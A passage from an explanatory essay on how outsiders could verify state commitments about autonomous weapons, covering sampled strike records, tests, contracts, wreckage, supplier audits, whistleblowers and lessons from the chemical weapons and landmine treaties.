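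The calculation holds only if the records are complete and genuine. Suppose an army carried out 10,000 attacks, 200 of which broke the rule, and the records of 150 of those 200 are missing. Only 50 of the remaining 9,850 records show a breach, so the chance that a sample of 150 includes one falls from 95% to about 53%. If all 200 are missing, the chance is zero however many records inspectors open. Inspectors also have to recognize the breaches they see. If they recognize only half, their chance of finding one in a sample of 150 from complete records is 78% instead of 95%.

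Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how early safeguards focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

Inspectors could test whether an archive is complete by starting from the strikes. They could take 50 drone strikes known from satellite images, videos or hospital reports and ask for the sealed record of each. If a tenth of all strikes had no record, they would find at least one gap with a probability of

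1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%.

This assumes that the strikes outsiders know about are typical. Armies may be less careful with their records in places where nobody is watching.

In a follow-up paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann recommend combining the records with routine site inspections and each state's own intelligence. They expect intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to threaten another country, because powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing. That argument has weakened since Ukraine and Russia began developing software for such weapons during a war, when outsiders cannot easily tell a test from an ordinary attack.

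### Legal reviews, tests and contracts

States can also exchange documents about their weapons. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS encouraged them to share their practices for legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and trade secrets. Outsiders would learn more from the reviews themselves. If a review had approved a drone only for use against armoured vehicles in open country, other governments could cite it when the drone appeared over a town. But the state that owns the weapon decides what to release, and its army may later use the weapon differently from how the review says it expects to.

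Test results are more convincing if outsiders help to design the test. Observers could watch a drone search a range containing tanks, buses and human-shaped dummies, and record what it attacks, without access to its code. However, they would learn only how one version of the software behaved on one day. Altmann recommends borrowing from European arms control, in which states observed each other's exercises and exchanged photographs and basic data on their major weapons.

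Contracts can show what an army asked for. A UNODA summary of a SIPRI briefing describes procurement as the stage at which armies specify how people and machines will work together. An army could require that a drone fire only after receiving an operator's code, keep sealed records, and stop searching after 15 minutes. If these requirements were published, legislators and journalists could ask whether the delivered drones met them. They would not see secret contracts or changes that soldiers made at the front. Such changes matter most for cheap drones that small workshops can modify.

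The September talks left outsiders with less basis for questioning states' weapons purchases. The December draft had included a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The chair removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that such weapons would reach other users.

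### Strikes and wreckage

Outsiders can study an attack without the attacker's permission. Lamberth and Scharre suggest basing some rules on behaviour that others can see, such as how armed autonomous ships act near other vessels. A rival navy could check whether a ship kept its distance, whatever software it ran.

Autonomy itself is harder to observe. Altmann lists two warning signs: reactions that seem too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Either sign would justify opening the sealed records but would not prove a breach.

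Such evidence may prove little, as a case from Libya shows. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones were among the weapons used to hunt retreating fighters the year before. It described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer said that an operator had to choose the target. The report did not establish whether any drone had selected a person on its own, and three years later Altmann said only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" there.

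Wreckage can reveal a drone's camera, processor and radio, and sometimes its software or flight log. If a drone had no radio or cable and hit a moving truck an hour after launch, it almost certainly found the truck by itself. Most cases would be less clear. For example, software that recognizes people might be meant to help the drone avoid them. The side that was attacked tends to collect the wreckage, so other governments would want a neutral laboratory to examine it.

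### Suppliers and whistleblowers

A company that runs its model in its own data centres, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, can partly see how a customer uses the model. If the customer agreed, the company could publish how many requests involved targeting and how many it blocked. But it would see only the requests, not the strikes, and reporting a breach would mean accusing its own customer.

An independent auditor would be more credible. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Some chips can already produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded, so an auditor could confirm that a data centre was running an approved model without reading anyone's requests. The research group Oxford Martin AIGI is cautiously optimistic about such methods, but doubts that industry's tools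 will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. These audits also would not cover a model that an army runs on its own computers, or the small classifier on a drone.

People inside an army can report things that no device records, such as pressure from a commander to approve targets faster. Much of what the public knows about Lavender and the Minab investigation comes from unnamed officers and officials. But outsiders may be unable to check such accounts. The Israeli army disputed the one about Lavender, and outsiders had no records to settle the matter. Insiders may also come forward late. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the scale of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme only when he defected in 1989, 17 years after his country had signed the treaty banning such weapons.

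Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations. Such laws would need to protect people who report, since revealing military secrets is usually a crime. Sealed records would make these reports more useful, because an investigator could open the record of the strike a soldier described.

### Chemical weapons and landmines

The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the most thorough inspection systems in arms control. States declare their production sites and stocks, and inspectors visit them, take samples and compare the declarations with trade records. Any member can also request a surprise "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that members have declared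 97 production facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification system has gaps. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after joining. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because such a request is a serious accusation against another government. The inspectors' methods also depend on physical evidence, such as a chemical plant's tanks, pipes and raw materials, and residues that a laboratory can detect. A change to a drone's software need not leave physical evidence of this kind.

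The 1997 landmine treaty relies more on openness. Members report their stocks and the mines they have destroyed each year, but they do not have to accept routine inspections. Gubrud and Altmann say that, in practice, a network of independent researchers now called the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor verifies compliance. They want a similar body for autonomous weapons. It could start collecting contracts, test reports, wreckage and testimony in one place without any government's permission. It would still struggle to confirm a report that an army has no drones with a forbidden target profile, which is much harder to check than a count of mines.

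The recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty had little to do with verification. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they thought they might need mines against Russia, which had never joined. Better inspections among the members would not have changed that. The five left openly, after giving the six months' notice the treaty requires. Ukraine is at war, so it could not complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. In 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty does not provide for this.

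A public commitment on autonomous weapons could include a similar notice period. Six months' warning would give rivals time to respond, which is what Nitze wanted from verification. But a government in a desperate war might not wait six months.

### Which commitments are easiest to check

Lamberth and Scharre found that complete bans on a weapon have generally held up better in war than rules that allow it in some circumstances. Complete bans are also easier to check, because outsiders do not need to know much about the circumstances of an attack. The table ranks three commitments from easiest to hardest to check.

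| Commitment | What could reveal a breach | What outsiders could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Never use target profiles that represent people | Contracts, sales material, tests, wreckage or an insider's account | A forbidden profile on a drone that looks like a permitted one |
| Keep searches within a published area and time | Flight logs, fuel or battery capacity, and the distance from launch to impact | When the drone stopped travelling and began to search |
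| Have a person approve each strike | Sealed records, the number of operators and testimony | Strikes without records, and how much the person understood |

A promise never to use target profiles that represent people would be difficult to check from strikes alone, because human pilots also use drones to kill individual soldiers. But one authentic contract, manual or test of a weapon with such profiles would be strong evidence against the government, wherever and however it planned to use the weapon. An army would also find it hard to develop these weapons in large numbers without many engineers and soldiers knowing.

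Limits on area and time require more information to check, since a 20-minute search might be allowed in a desert and forbidden near a town. Outsiders can check such limits only if the government publishes them. Hardware can help, because a drone with a 15-minute battery cannot search for an hour. It is less helpful for long-range drones, which need fuel to reach their target area and could use the same fuel to keep searching.

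Officials most often promise that a person will approve attacks, and this promise is the hardest to check. Damage to a target doesn't show whether a person approved the attack, so outsiders depend almost entirely on the military's own records. Even a genuine record may show only that an officer pressed a button after 20 seconds, and not whether the officer assessed the target.

### Whether to promise what nobody can fully check

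Some people think a limit is not worth promising if nobody can verify it. An American commission on AI and national security said in 2021 that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it. The worry is reasonable because an honest army might give up an advantage that a dishonest one secretly keeps. Altmann agrees that arms control treaties need verification, but says that governments have sometimes used a supposed lack of verification as a pretext for rejecting agreements they disliked.

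States have kept several promises without formal verification. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on blinding lasers, expanding bullets, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. These bans may have held because armies did not much want the weapons. Lamberth and Scharre's history supports this explanation, finding that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. The lack of verification therefore matters most for weapons that might decide a war.

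Imperfect verification can still be enough in many cases. In the earlier game of temptation, a state gained 1 by delegating while its rival showed restraint. If others detect the breach with probability *q*, and detection costs the state *c*, cheating does not pay when

*q* × *c* > 1.

If the penalty for breaking a commitment is twice the gain, the chance of detection must be above 50% to deter violations. If the penalty is four times the gain, a chance above 25% is enough. Sampled records, wreckage and whistleblowers together might make detection that likely for a widespread practice, but probably not for a few secret strikes.

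Verification also protects governments that keep their commitments. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 that found a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An army that can prove a person approved its strikes is less likely to provoke such a response by mistake, so it has a reason to keep sealed records even if no treaty requires them. It needs to start keeping them before the first disputed strike, because it can't record afterwards what was on a pilot's screen.
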